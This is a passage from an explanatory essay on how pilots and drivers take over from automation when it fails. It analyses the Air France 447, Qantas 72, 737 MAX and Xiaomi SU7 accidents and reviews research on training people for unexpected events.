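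Startle and surprise often occur together, but either can occur alone. A pilot who knows that a loud alarm is coming may still jump. A pilot who slowly realises that the altimeter is wrong may be very surprised without being startled. A burst tyre can cause both, because the driver hears a bang and finds that the car no longer responds as expected.

Surprise adds a step to the takeover because the driver or pilot has to replace one explanation of what is happening with another while still controlling the vehicle. This uses attention even if the correct action is simple, which helps explain how people can fail at a manoeuvre they know well.

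In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman and colleagues, 2017), 20 airline pilots had to recover from an aerodynamic stall in a motion simulator. They followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall was unexpected than when they knew it was coming.

A lack of skill cannot easily explain this difference, because the pilots did better at the same kind of recovery when they expected it. Surprise is a likely cause, but it may work in several ways. An unexpected stall can happen while a pilot is looking elsewhere, and it leaves no time to rehearse the first action mentally. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of not expecting the stall, but not how much of that effect is due to workload.

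Someone whose car has driven perfectly for months may spend the first seconds of a takeover wondering why the car is braking. This is another reason to think that experiments with frequent takeover requests make taking over look easier than it is.

### Which load should be low, and when

Bainbridge's premise that a person taking over should be less loaded than average is more useful without the comparison with an average. The person should have enough time to do everything that cannot wait between having to take over and getting the vehicle or process steady. Any other task should stop by itself or be easy to abandon. For example, a United Nations rule requires a film on the car's display to stop at the takeover request, which lowers the driver's load at the right moment.

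Before the takeover, the workload should be high enough to keep the person awake. Someone who may have to take over without warning also needs to keep following the situation, so some of that workload has to come from the driving or flying itself. A gripping phone call can keep a Level 2 driver alert, but the driver may still miss the lorry ahead.

A Level 3 driver is allowed to stop watching the road, so the time budget for a takeover has to include time to understand the traffic situation again. A podcast is probably harmless because the driver can ignore it at once. A laptop on the driver's knees is worse, even if the work on it is easy, because the driver has to move it before steering. A crying child in the back seat may be worse still, because the crying can continue during the takeover.

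## Takeovers in aviation and road emergencies

Experimenters can vary skill, workload and time separately, but in a real emergency they all change together. Accident investigations therefore offer a test of Bainbridge's argument as a whole. This section covers two Airbus A330 flights, one that crashed and one that landed, the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, and the crash of a Xiaomi electric car on a Chinese motorway. The role of skill and workload in each case depends on what the automation did, what the people in control knew, how long they had and what they needed to do.

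### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became false, and the autopilot disconnected. Less than five minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

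The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. The times below come from the bureau's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, and the copilot flying says he has the controls |
| 5 s | A stall warning sounds briefly, after he has pulled the nose up |
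| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The airspeed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins as the aircraft climbs through about 37,500 feet |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The copilot who was flying took over almost at once, but then kept the nose high for most of the next four minutes.

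Bainbridge's second premise, that a failure calls for unusual actions, only partly fits this flight. The investigators simulated about the first 50 seconds and found that, without the copilot's inputs, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left while its pitch and altitude changed little. The pilots needed to keep the wings level, hold the nose steady and set a suitable thrust. The thrust had frozen slightly below what level flight required, so they would have had to adjust it before long. But the 46-second deadline came from the climb, which used up the aircraft's speed, and not from the failure itself.

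These actions are routine near the ground but unfamiliar in cruise, where the autopilot normally flies. At high altitude the normal angle of attack is close to the angle at which the aircraft stalls, so a pilot has to make small control movements. The loss of airspeed data had also changed how the controls responded in roll. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at that height. Both had practised for false airspeed readings within the previous six months, but in a simulated climb just after take-off, with no alarms and the normal protection against stalling still working.

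This looks more like a skill the copilots never learned than one they had lost, though skill fade may also have contributed. The copilot flying had made one landing in the previous 30 days and his colleague two, both fewer than the average for the long-haul captains Haslbeck and colleagues tested. An internal Air France safety review also found that long-haul pilots, and pilots trained from scratch, sometimes had poor handling skills. This evidence doesn't show how well either man had flown by hand earlier in his career.

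Workload clearly mattered. One copilot was absorbed in correcting the roll, moving the sidestick almost from stop to stop. The other read out messages from the alerting display, which listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of autothrust, but not the fault itself. He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. When the nose came down a little, he apparently thought the problem was solved and went back to looking for the cause. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

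The pilots received too much information, and some of it was misleading. The messages showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots fear flying too fast. The flight director's command bars disappeared and reappeared, and began indicating a climb shortly before the long stall warning. The BEA thinks the copilot may have followed them.

The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was deep in a stall. Lowering the nose restored valid readings and restarted the warning. At least twice, the copilot seems to have responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning again. The captain, who had not seen how the trouble began, came back to a warning that kept starting and stopping. By then, perhaps only a very determined crew that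 understood the situation could have recovered.

### Qantas 72

Another A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. After two minutes the flight control computers, which keep running when the autopilot is off, pitched the nose down without a pilot command. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, most of them when they hit the ceiling or fell back from it, but the crew landed the aircraft.

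The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dive to a gap in the software (*In-flight upset*, 2011). The computers compared three readings of the angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single false reading, but if a second came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could accept it and lower the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening.

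James Albright, a pilot who writes case studies of accidents, quotes the detailed account of what the crew did. The captain saw that the speed and altitude on his display were fluctuating, while the display on the other side and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by those. He briefly engaged a second autopilot, then switched it off as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required. The crew of Air France 447 did not follow that procedure. The captain also sent for the first officer, who was on a break in the cabin.

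When the nose dropped, the captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, after which it responded normally. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds before he brought it back to its altitude. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first, and again the controls did not respond for at least two seconds.

The crew had a heavy workload. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly for the rest of the flight, and messages scrolled past faster than the pilots could deal with them. They could not silence the alerts, but they divided the work among themselves. The captain flew, the first officer spoke to air traffic control, and the second officer dealt with the cabin. They telephoned the airline's maintenance staff in Sydney, who suggested switching off one of the flight control computers, but this did not stop the warnings. The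 crew never found the fault. They stopped relying on the messages, chose the nearest suitable airport, descended cautiously in case of another dive, and checked the controls before the approach. They landed about 50 minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

The flight is evidence against any claim that high workload makes a takeover fail. It also shows that people can take over successfully without knowing what is wrong, as on the cruise ship that Strauch described. Help also came later than on the Air France flight. The first officer reached the cockpit more than seven minutes after the disconnection, whereas the Air France captain was back in a little over a minute and a half.

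It is harder to say how much the captain's skill contributed. Albright thinks he saved the flight, and cites his experience as a US Navy fighter pilot. The ATSB judged the crew's responses timely and appropriate, but it also found that each false command was brief and that this design fault was very unlikely to have caused anything worse. Skill could not have helped during those first two seconds, because the computers were not responding to the sidestick. It probably mattered more afterwards, when an abrupt correction or a mistaken response to the stall warnings could have created a new danger.

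The pilots of Qantas 72 also had easier conditions than those of Air France 447. Both crews heard stall warnings that seemed not to make sense. The Qantas pilots were flying in clear daylight and still had two sound sources of airspeed, so they could tell that the warnings were false and were right to disregard them. The Air France pilots were in cloud at night, and for a short time all their airspeed readings were unreliable. They also disregarded the stall warnings, but theirs were real, and the error was fatal.

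### The Boeing 737 MAX

Automation also acted against the pilots in the two 737 MAX accidents, but it did so repeatedly and close to the ground. Lion Air 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 after about twelve minutes of flight, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after about six minutes, killing 157.

Both aircraft had a system called MCAS, which lowered the nose if the angle of attack became too high during manual flight with the flaps up. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and on both flights that sensor gave a false high reading. The sequence then went like this:

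1. MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about nine seconds, pushing the nose down.
2. The pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control column, which stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back.
3. About five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again, because the sensor still gave a high reading.

To end the cycle, the pilots had to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, a step in the existing memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. When Boeing estimated four seconds for the first response, it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, counter it with the controls and trim, and follow that procedure if necessary, all without exceptional skill.

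The action was easy, but recognising the need for it was hard, as with the DC-9 and the wrongly shut-down propeller in Wiener and Curry's review. Pilots had learned that a runaway stabiliser moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped and started. Pulling back on the column, which interrupts some stabiliser faults, did not stop MCAS. Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no reason to suspect it.

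The false sensor reading also set off other alerts. From around take-off, one pilot's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides disagreed about speed and altitude. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor failure, so the test pilots did not face the shaking column or the other warnings. The board found that multiple alerts can increase workload, and that the alerts in the real emergencies had not led pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure when the stabiliser first moved. It recommended that manufacturers take account of every alert a failure may produce when they estimate how pilots will respond.

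Of the four cases, this one most clearly supports Bainbridge's premise about workload. Boeing had estimated how pilots would respond to a single problem, but the failure gave them several. An estimate based on low workload will tend to overestimate how well equally skilled pilots respond under high workload.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the day before the first accident, another crew faced the same fault. The column shook and MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose, but the pilots, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, eventually used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta. On the accident flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times while the first officer looked for a procedure in the handbook. After the captain handed over the controls, the first officer used shorter trim inputs that did not fully undo each MCAS movement, and the aircraft dived into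 the sea.

The Indonesian investigators attributed the crew's difficulties partly to the situation and partly to weak handling, checklist use and teamwork. They noted that instructors had seen these weaknesses in training. These findings support the idea that skill matters in a takeover, but do not show that automation had eroded the pilots' skill.

Knowing the right action was not enough for the second crew. Boeing had told airlines how to respond after the Lion Air accident, and the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches. By then the stabiliser was far out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, with the engines still at take-off thrust. The air pressed so hard on the tail that the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed, so the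 takeover also required the crew to manage thrust amid all the alarms.

### A Xiaomi SU7 at 116 km/h

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling on a motorway in Anhui province, China, with its Level 2 automation on. Roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic to the other carriageway. The car hit a concrete barrier, killing the three young women inside.

Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data a few days later:

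| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver-assistance system is on, with the car at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car warns of mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns that the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turning the wheel about 22 degrees left and pressing the brake pedal 31 per cent of the way |
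| 22:44:26 | The wheel is about 1 degree to the right and the brake pedal is at 38 per cent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

The driver made the first input about one second after the warning, close to the average for the professional test drivers described earlier. Impact came two to four seconds after the warning, so the takeover buffer was one to three seconds. These figures are approximate because the published times are in whole seconds.

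Even with a positive buffer, the car might have been unable to stop. At 116 km/h, a driver with three seconds left has to brake at about 5.4 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is hard but possible. With one second left, the figure is 16, roughly twice what tyres can achieve on a dry road. The last recorded speed before the impact was 97 km/h. The driver might have braked harder, but the timeline is not precise enough, to fractions of a second, to show whether that would have prevented the crash or only made it less severe. Steering was an alternative only if there was a clear path.

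Braking is an ordinary action, and the driver started it quickly. If the driver only noticed the barrier when the warning sounded, neither greater skill nor a lighter workload could have helped much. The case is then one of the fast failures that Bainbridge wanted to leave to automation.

But the time budget may have begun before the car's warning, because a driver who was watching the road might have seen signs, cones or lights before the car detected an obstacle. The earlier alerts suggest that this driver's attention or hands had wandered at times, but the last one came more than seven minutes before the end, so they don't show where the driver was looking when the roadworks came into view. The timeline comes from the carmaker, which had an interest in how people read it.

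### Testing the premises

Bainbridge's first premise, that something is wrong, holds in all four cases, since that is why they were investigated. The cases differ in how well they fit the rest of her argument.

| Case | Did it call for an unusual action? | Did skill affect the outcome? | Did workload affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Only because the pilots rarely flew by hand at that height | Very probably | Yes |
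| Qantas 72 | Yes, mainly in distrusting the displays and messages | Probably, after the controls responded | It was high, but the crew coped |
| 737 MAX | Yes, because a known procedure did not seem to fit the fault | Probably | Yes |
| Xiaomi SU7 | No | Unclear | Unclear, with so little time |

The premise about fading skill has the least support. There is no good evidence in any of these cases that the person once had the necessary skill and lost it by relying on automation. The Air France copilots had not trained for manual flight in cruise, and the Lion Air crew's weaknesses had already appeared in training. Some of Casner's pilots may have had trouble with false airspeed for the same reason.

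The three accident flights give more support to Bainbridge's point about lacking a current picture of the process. On each flight, the pilots had to work out what the aircraft was doing from instruments that contradicted one another, a difficulty not faced by the operator in Bainbridge's plant, who could trust the temperature gauge.

### The crews who did not crash

These four cases cannot show how often takeovers fail, because a successful takeover may be recorded only as a line in a maintenance log. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France captains filed safety reports on nine incidents of unreliable airspeed in the airline's A330s and A340s. When the airline searched its flight data after the accident, it found six more that had no safety report. So 40 per cent of the known incidents were missing from the safety reports, even at an airline that routinely recorded and analysed its flights.

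Uneventful cases also help investigators separate the causes of an accident from things that happen on every such flight. The BEA studied 13 other occasions when an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise.

| | Air France 447 | The 13 other flights |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected by itself | Yes | All 13 |
| Stall warning sounded | Yes | 9 |
| Crew applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure | No | None, as far as the data and the crews' accounts show |
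| Aircraft stayed within its safe limits | No | All 13 |

The Air France crew did not follow the procedure, but neither did the other crews, so this does not by itself explain the crash. Most of the other crews held a normal cruise attitude or descended a little, and their airspeed came back. Many of them also found the stall warning surprising and inconsistent with the situation, so doubting it does not set the Air France crew apart either.

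In 2003 the pilots of a TAM Airlines A330 also reacted abruptly at first to the kind of failure that occurred on Air France 447. They made extreme control movements, sometimes both pilots at once, and raised the nose to 13 degrees. Air France 447 differed in that its nose stayed up. The TAM pilots pushed theirs down firmly whenever the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

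The 13 flights are not a random sample, since the investigators needed recorded data and a report from the crew, so they do not show that one such failure in 14 ends in a crash. The failures were also fairly short, and the conditions varied. Still, the flights are strong evidence that ordinary airline pilots can usually manage this takeover, even when they do not fully understand the failure. Four of the 13 crews had not identified it as unreliable airspeed.

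The Qantas fault has even fewer comparable cases. The ATSB knew of three occasions, in more than 128 million hours of use, on which an air data unit of this type had failed in the same way. Only one led to a dive. The crews on the other two flights faced no emergency on the same scale, so most people have never heard of them.

### Judging with hindsight

The copilot of Air France 447 had reasons to believe the aircraft was flying too fast when it was stalling, so lowering the nose was less obvious to him than it seems to readers who know about the stall. He could hear rushing air and feel the aircraft shaking, which he had been trained to associate with both flying too fast and stalling. An arrow on his speed display indicated acceleration around the time the stall warning started. About a minute later, he said he had the impression they were going fast, and he pulled the thrust back to idle.

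To limit this bias, the BEA asked whether another crew would have acted the same way in that position. It judged that surprise at the disconnection was normal for any crew, and that others would probably also have ignored the first, brief stall warning. The investigators could understand the first sharp pull on the sidestick as a startled response. They found it much harder to explain why the copilot kept pulling, and offered several possibilities, including the flight director and an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. They ruled out a badly adjusted seat with reasonable certainty.

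This method is better than comparing the crew with an ideal pilot who knows the answer, but it still depends on judgement. A more direct test would be to surprise many crews in a simulator that reproduced the false speeds, the intermittent warnings and the flight director's commands.

### Design faults and lack of skill

Hindsight can also lead people to blame an accident on poor flying because the pilot could have saved the aircraft by pressing a switch. On the 737 MAX, pilots needed the switch only because a single bad sensor could cause the nose to pitch down, and the alarms made that need hard to see. Better design would have prevented the accidents whatever the pilots' skill, but better flying might also have prevented them even with the existing design, so evidence of a design fault does not show that skill was irrelevant.

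French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible for the crash of Air France 447. In 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found some errors of "imprudence" but no certain causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court reversed that decision. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reported, and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

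Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier trouble with the speed sensors. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) contrasted the court's wider chain of causes with a crash report that focused mainly on the pilots. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because the BEA's report also looked beyond the pilots. It listed the copilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall in its sequence of events, then explained these partly by the lack of high-altitude training, the confusing displays and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

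The word "solely" refers to legal responsibility and does not mean that the pilots' actions had no effect. The aircraft would probably not have stalled when it did if the copilot had held the nose steady. The verdict is also not final, as both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court.

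## Training people for takeovers they rarely face

The copilots of Air France 447 had recently practised for false airspeed readings, but in conditions unlike those they met in cruise. If a takeover needs more skill than average, as Bainbridge argued, people have to get that skill from practice. It is hard to find practice that still helps when the real failure looks different from the one they rehearsed.

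### What Bainbridge wanted operators to practise

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If that idea was laughable, she wrote, operators had to have simulator practice instead. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

How realistic the simulator has to be depends on the skill:

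| Skill | What operators can practise on |
|---|---|
| Knowing how the process basically behaves | A very primitive simulator |
| Reacting quickly and accurately | A high-fidelity simulator |
| Recognising a fault from settled readings | Simple pictures of the control panel |
| Recognising a fault from the way readings change | A simulator that reproduces the changes over time |

No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave if it has never happened. Bainbridge therefore wanted trainers to teach general strategies for such cases. Trainees can practise on rare problems they have never seen, using the information available to solve them. She thought written procedures were inadequate because they cannot cover every possibility. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions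 and then keep them in the plant to provide intelligence.

Her last point was that the most successful automation may need the largest spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in. Where alarms are frequent, they get plenty of experience in their normal work. Suppose an operator needs four practice runs a year to stay competent. If the automation fails once a month, real failures provide more than enough practice, but if it fails once in 25 years, the operator needs about 100 practice runs for each real failure.

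Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) came to a similar view almost forty years later in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They concluded that airlines cannot train pilots for every unexpected event, so pilots need to be able to solve problems flexibly. They expect such events to become rarer and less alike as automation improves. Rehearsing past failures would then become less useful, even as pilots relied more on training for their experience.

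### Flying by hand on ordinary flights

Airline pilots can follow Bainbridge's first suggestion by switching off the autopilot on a normal flight. The FAA has encouraged this, but opportunities are limited in international flying, according to Petitt's *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft* (2018). She expected the modernisation of American air traffic control to reduce them further.

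Practising manual flying with passengers on board also carries some risk, because pilots may make more errors than they would with the autopilot on. A crew can reduce this risk by choosing a quiet moment, having the other pilot watch, and being ready to switch the autopilot back on.

A pilot who switches off the autopilot on a clear day knows what is about to happen and is flying an aircraft with no faults. This practice may keep hand-flying precise, although Casner and colleagues found that hand-eye skills last reasonably well even without regular practice. It gives the pilot no experience of recognising a failure. Petitt suggests that pilots' lack of understanding of automated aircraft may be a bigger problem than lost flying skill. If so, more hand-flying would not address the main weakness.

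Test pilots get much more practice than airline pilots at handling odd behaviour from an aircraft. Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* describes a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups in *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events* and concluded that airline pilots still need to practise manual flight. But the groups differ in selection and training as well as in hours of hand-flying, so comparing them cannot show how much hand-flying alone would help.

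### Emergencies that arrive on schedule

Pilots can practise emergencies safely in a simulator, but they often know which one is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether this matters. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies: an aerodynamic stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced these both as they are usually presented in training and unexpectedly.

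The pilots responded well when the emergency came as it did in training. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* reports that they responded more slowly and followed the correct procedure less well when the emergency came as a surprise. The review also describes a 1999 study by Beringer and Howard, in which pilots responded slowly and sometimes inappropriately to automation malfunctions.

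The pilots evidently knew the procedures, since they could carry them out when they expected the event. But scheduled practice had given them little experience of noticing an event and choosing the right procedure for it. Some of the difference may also come from the surprise itself, which better training could reduce but probably not remove.

This fits the earlier finding that 747 pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled instrument faults no better than the others. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that fewer than half of the pilots said their airline's recurrent training included such practice.

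### Making practice less predictable

The obvious remedy is to stop telling pilots what will happen in a training session. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues tested this in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), using 20 airline pilots and a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them hardly knew. If one engine fails, the thrust from the other makes the aircraft turn and roll. The pilot can counter this with the control surfaces on the wings and tail, but below about 80 knots these no longer produce enough force.

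Each pilot flew 14 practice runs with engine or rudder failures, about half an hour of flying in all. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated one kind of failure before moving to the next. The other ten had the failures in mixed order, with changes in the wind, the timing and the side affected. Their runs came in pairs. Before the first run of each pair they knew only that something would go wrong, and they got the explanation before the second.

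In the main test, the right engine gradually lost more than half its power after take-off began, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. None of the pilots had practised landing with both faults. They could manage it by keeping their speed up, or by using little power on a steeper approach.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
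| Landed somewhere else | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 | 4 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to identify the engine failure | 22.0 s | 20.5 s |

A difference as large as nine landings to two would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The pilots with varied practice did not identify the engine failure any faster, so their advantage seems to have come from understanding how speed and power affect control. Three pilots in the other group added power when they began to lose control, which made the problem worse.

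The benefit did not clearly extend to a different kind of surprise. In another test, the airspeed display slowly drifted away from the true speed, a fault unrelated to the practice runs. Pilots took an average of 118 seconds to identify it after varied practice and 136 seconds after predictable practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice helped pilots apply familiar principles to a new combination of faults, but the experiment provides no good evidence that it made them better at handling surprises in general. With ten pilots per group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

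The experiment also does not show how long the benefit lasts, because the tests came soon after the practice. A later experiment gives some reason for doubt. Landman, Pennings and colleagues (2022), in *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability*, taught 76 volunteers, who did not have to be pilots, to fly a spaceship in a computer game and disarm mines by pressing sequences of keys. One group practised a single sequence per session, another practised mixed sequences from the start, and a third moved gradually from separate to mixed practice.

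Straight after training, the group that had practised one sequence at a time was slowest when the mines were mixed. But the group with mixed practice from the start made the most errors on a new type of mine, whose sequence combined parts of two they had learned. A week later, neither difference remained. By then all the volunteers had taken the first round of tests, which included mixed mines, so those tests may have helped some of them catch up.

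The result for the new mine seems to contradict the experiment with airline pilots, who did better on a new problem after varied practice. Varied practice may have helped the pilots because they already knew how to fly, whereas the volunteers were learning the whole task. People may need to master the basic response before variety helps them. The game was also very different from flying, so researchers would need to test this explanation with pilots at different stages of training.

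Trainees may also learn less if they get no help. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024) trained 45 private and commercial pilots to deal with failures of an autopilot and the equipment it relies on. One third received the solution before each failure, one third worked it out with two hints, and one third worked it out without hints. In six test scenarios, some with new failures, the pilots who had trained with hints were the most likely to diagnose the fault correctly. Those who had trained without hints were less likely to do so, but they chose a suitable autopilot mode faster than the pilots who had received the solutions.

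This result is encouraging because it concerns cognitive skills, where the evidence of fading is most worrying. But again, the pilots took the test on the same day as the training. An airline that trains its pilots every six or twelve months needs to know what they can still do just before the next session.

### Teaching pilots to pause

Another approach is to teach a routine for recovering from the shock, whatever its cause. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) taught 12 airline pilots four steps: calm down, observe, outline the problem, and lead with a plan. Another 12 pilots practised the same failures without the routine.

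The pilots who were taught the routine made better decisions but were worse at immediate responses, such as stopping a sudden roll. The instructors had stressed that flying the aircraft came first, yet some pilots began the routine at the wrong moment. This result is awkward for Bainbridge's argument, because a routine meant to free up mental capacity is another task that competes with the takeover during the first few seconds.

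Pilots often don't use such routines when nobody is asking them to:

| Situation | Pilots | Used the routine |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment that asked pilots to use it | 12 | In full in 90% of cases |
| Airline simulator session after a video lesson | 38 | 18% |
| Startle or surprise on real flights at one airline | 217 | 39% |

The routines differed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The second row comes from *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2019). The third comes from *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025), a survey at a European airline that had taught its pilots to sit back, breathe slowly, relax their muscles and check on their colleague.

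Of the pilots in that survey who had been startled or surprised in flight, 89 per cent said the method made them better prepared. This is their own opinion, and only 239 of the airline's roughly 3,500 pilots answered. One reason pilots gave for not using the method was the urge to act quickly. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the startle paradox, because the method is hardest to apply when it would help most.

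There is still a good case for treating startle as a separate problem. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots listened to numbers during simulated emergencies and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. They responded more slowly when they reported being more startled, but not when they reported being more surprised. However, the task measured spare attention and did not test whether pilots understood the emergency, which is what surprise would be expected to impair.

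Simulator exercises can also teach the wrong habit. In a 2023 experiment by Landman and colleagues, 20 airline pilots deliberately flew on past the stall alarms before recovering, an exercise designed to show them what a stall feels like. Another 20 started in a stall and had to recover at once. In a later surprise test, the first group lowered the nose less firmly and felt more pressed for time, apparently because the exercise had taught them to wait before recovering.

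### What regulators ask of airlines

Aviation regulators have adopted some of these ideas. Chen and colleagues note that both the FAA and its European counterpart now include startle and surprise in their rules for training pilots to prevent and recover from upsets, in which an aircraft unintentionally leaves its normal range of attitudes or speeds. US airlines must also give pilots simulator practice in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, a situation the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle.

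The international guidance includes *AUPRTA Rev 3.0* (2017), a training aid from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The manufacturers who contributed to it all agreed on the recommended actions for stalls and upsets, and on the training scenarios. Their agreement helps pilots who move between aircraft types, because they don't have to unlearn one recovery technique to use another.

Regulators still rely on standard tests, which make it harder to surprise pilots. Landman and colleagues (2018) point out that the rules require standardised scenarios in pilots' regular checks, and that airlines may organise the training for these checks just as predictably. Standard tests do let examiners compare pilots fairly and confirm that each can perform the basic manoeuvres. Airlines could keep these tests and vary the training around them, as some already do.

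Mohrmann (2026) argues in *Solving the brittleness problem* that commercial aviation has built its safety on standardisation and compliance, and that crews in recent accidents responded poorly when a complex system became ambiguous. But standardisation helped to make flying very safe, so an airline that weakened it to encourage improvisation could easily become less safe overall.

### Practice for drivers

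Drivers have much more to gain from a first practice session than pilots do, because most have never rehearsed a takeover. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover. If drivers averaged 3.7 seconds on their first takeover and 2.7 on their second, and times were log-normally distributed with a standard deviation of half of each average, the share responding too late for a seven-second time budget would fall from 5.6 to 1.2 per cent.

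That calculation assumes that slow drivers improve in proportion to everyone else and that the gain lasts. In experiments, though, drivers usually make their second takeover soon after the first and know that another may come. Rydström and colleagues found that drivers also became faster with repetition in real traffic, but those takeovers were not urgent. Neither result shows how a driver would do after a year without an urgent request, or whether faster drivers also steer and brake better.

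Explanation without practice seems to help little. Classroom training did not prevent crashes on the Swedish test track, and in the American experiment by Russell and colleagues, teaching drivers about the car's abilities did not change how quickly they responded. These results fit Bainbridge's view that people who learn about a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably won't understand much of it or remember it when they need it.

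A better course would put drivers in a simulator or on a test track and mix routine requests with silent failures, without announcing which was next. The pilot experiments suggest starting with the basic response and adding variety once drivers can perform it. Hans and Adamy's remote drivers, who had a supervisor beside the controls, needed far fewer interventions after their first 400 km, but few car owners would pay for training on that scale.

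A carmaker could offer cheaper practice by having the car issue occasional takeover requests on quiet roads. Bainbridge considered a similar idea for keeping plant operators alert, but thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Drivers might also start to treat a real request as another drill. Clearly labelling the exercise would avoid both problems, but it would also remove the surprise, so drivers would mainly learn the movements of taking over.

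The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping sets requirements for approving the car, so any requirement to train the driver would have to come from elsewhere, such as national licensing rules. Training would take a lot of time relative to the number of emergencies. If every owner practised for an hour a year and one in 100 faced an urgent takeover that year, owners would spend 100 hours practising for every takeover in which it might help. Airlines accept a ratio like that because one pilot's mistake can kill hundreds of people, and because they can require pilots to attend training.

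## Longer warnings, automatic stopping and the rules on takeover

Training prepares people for hard takeovers, but designers can also make takeovers easier or rarer. They can warn drivers earlier and keep them as the fallback, as Level 3 does, or leave the person driving and have automation step in only when the person fails. Level 4 goes furthest, because the car needs no takeover within its operating limits.

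### Warning the driver earlier

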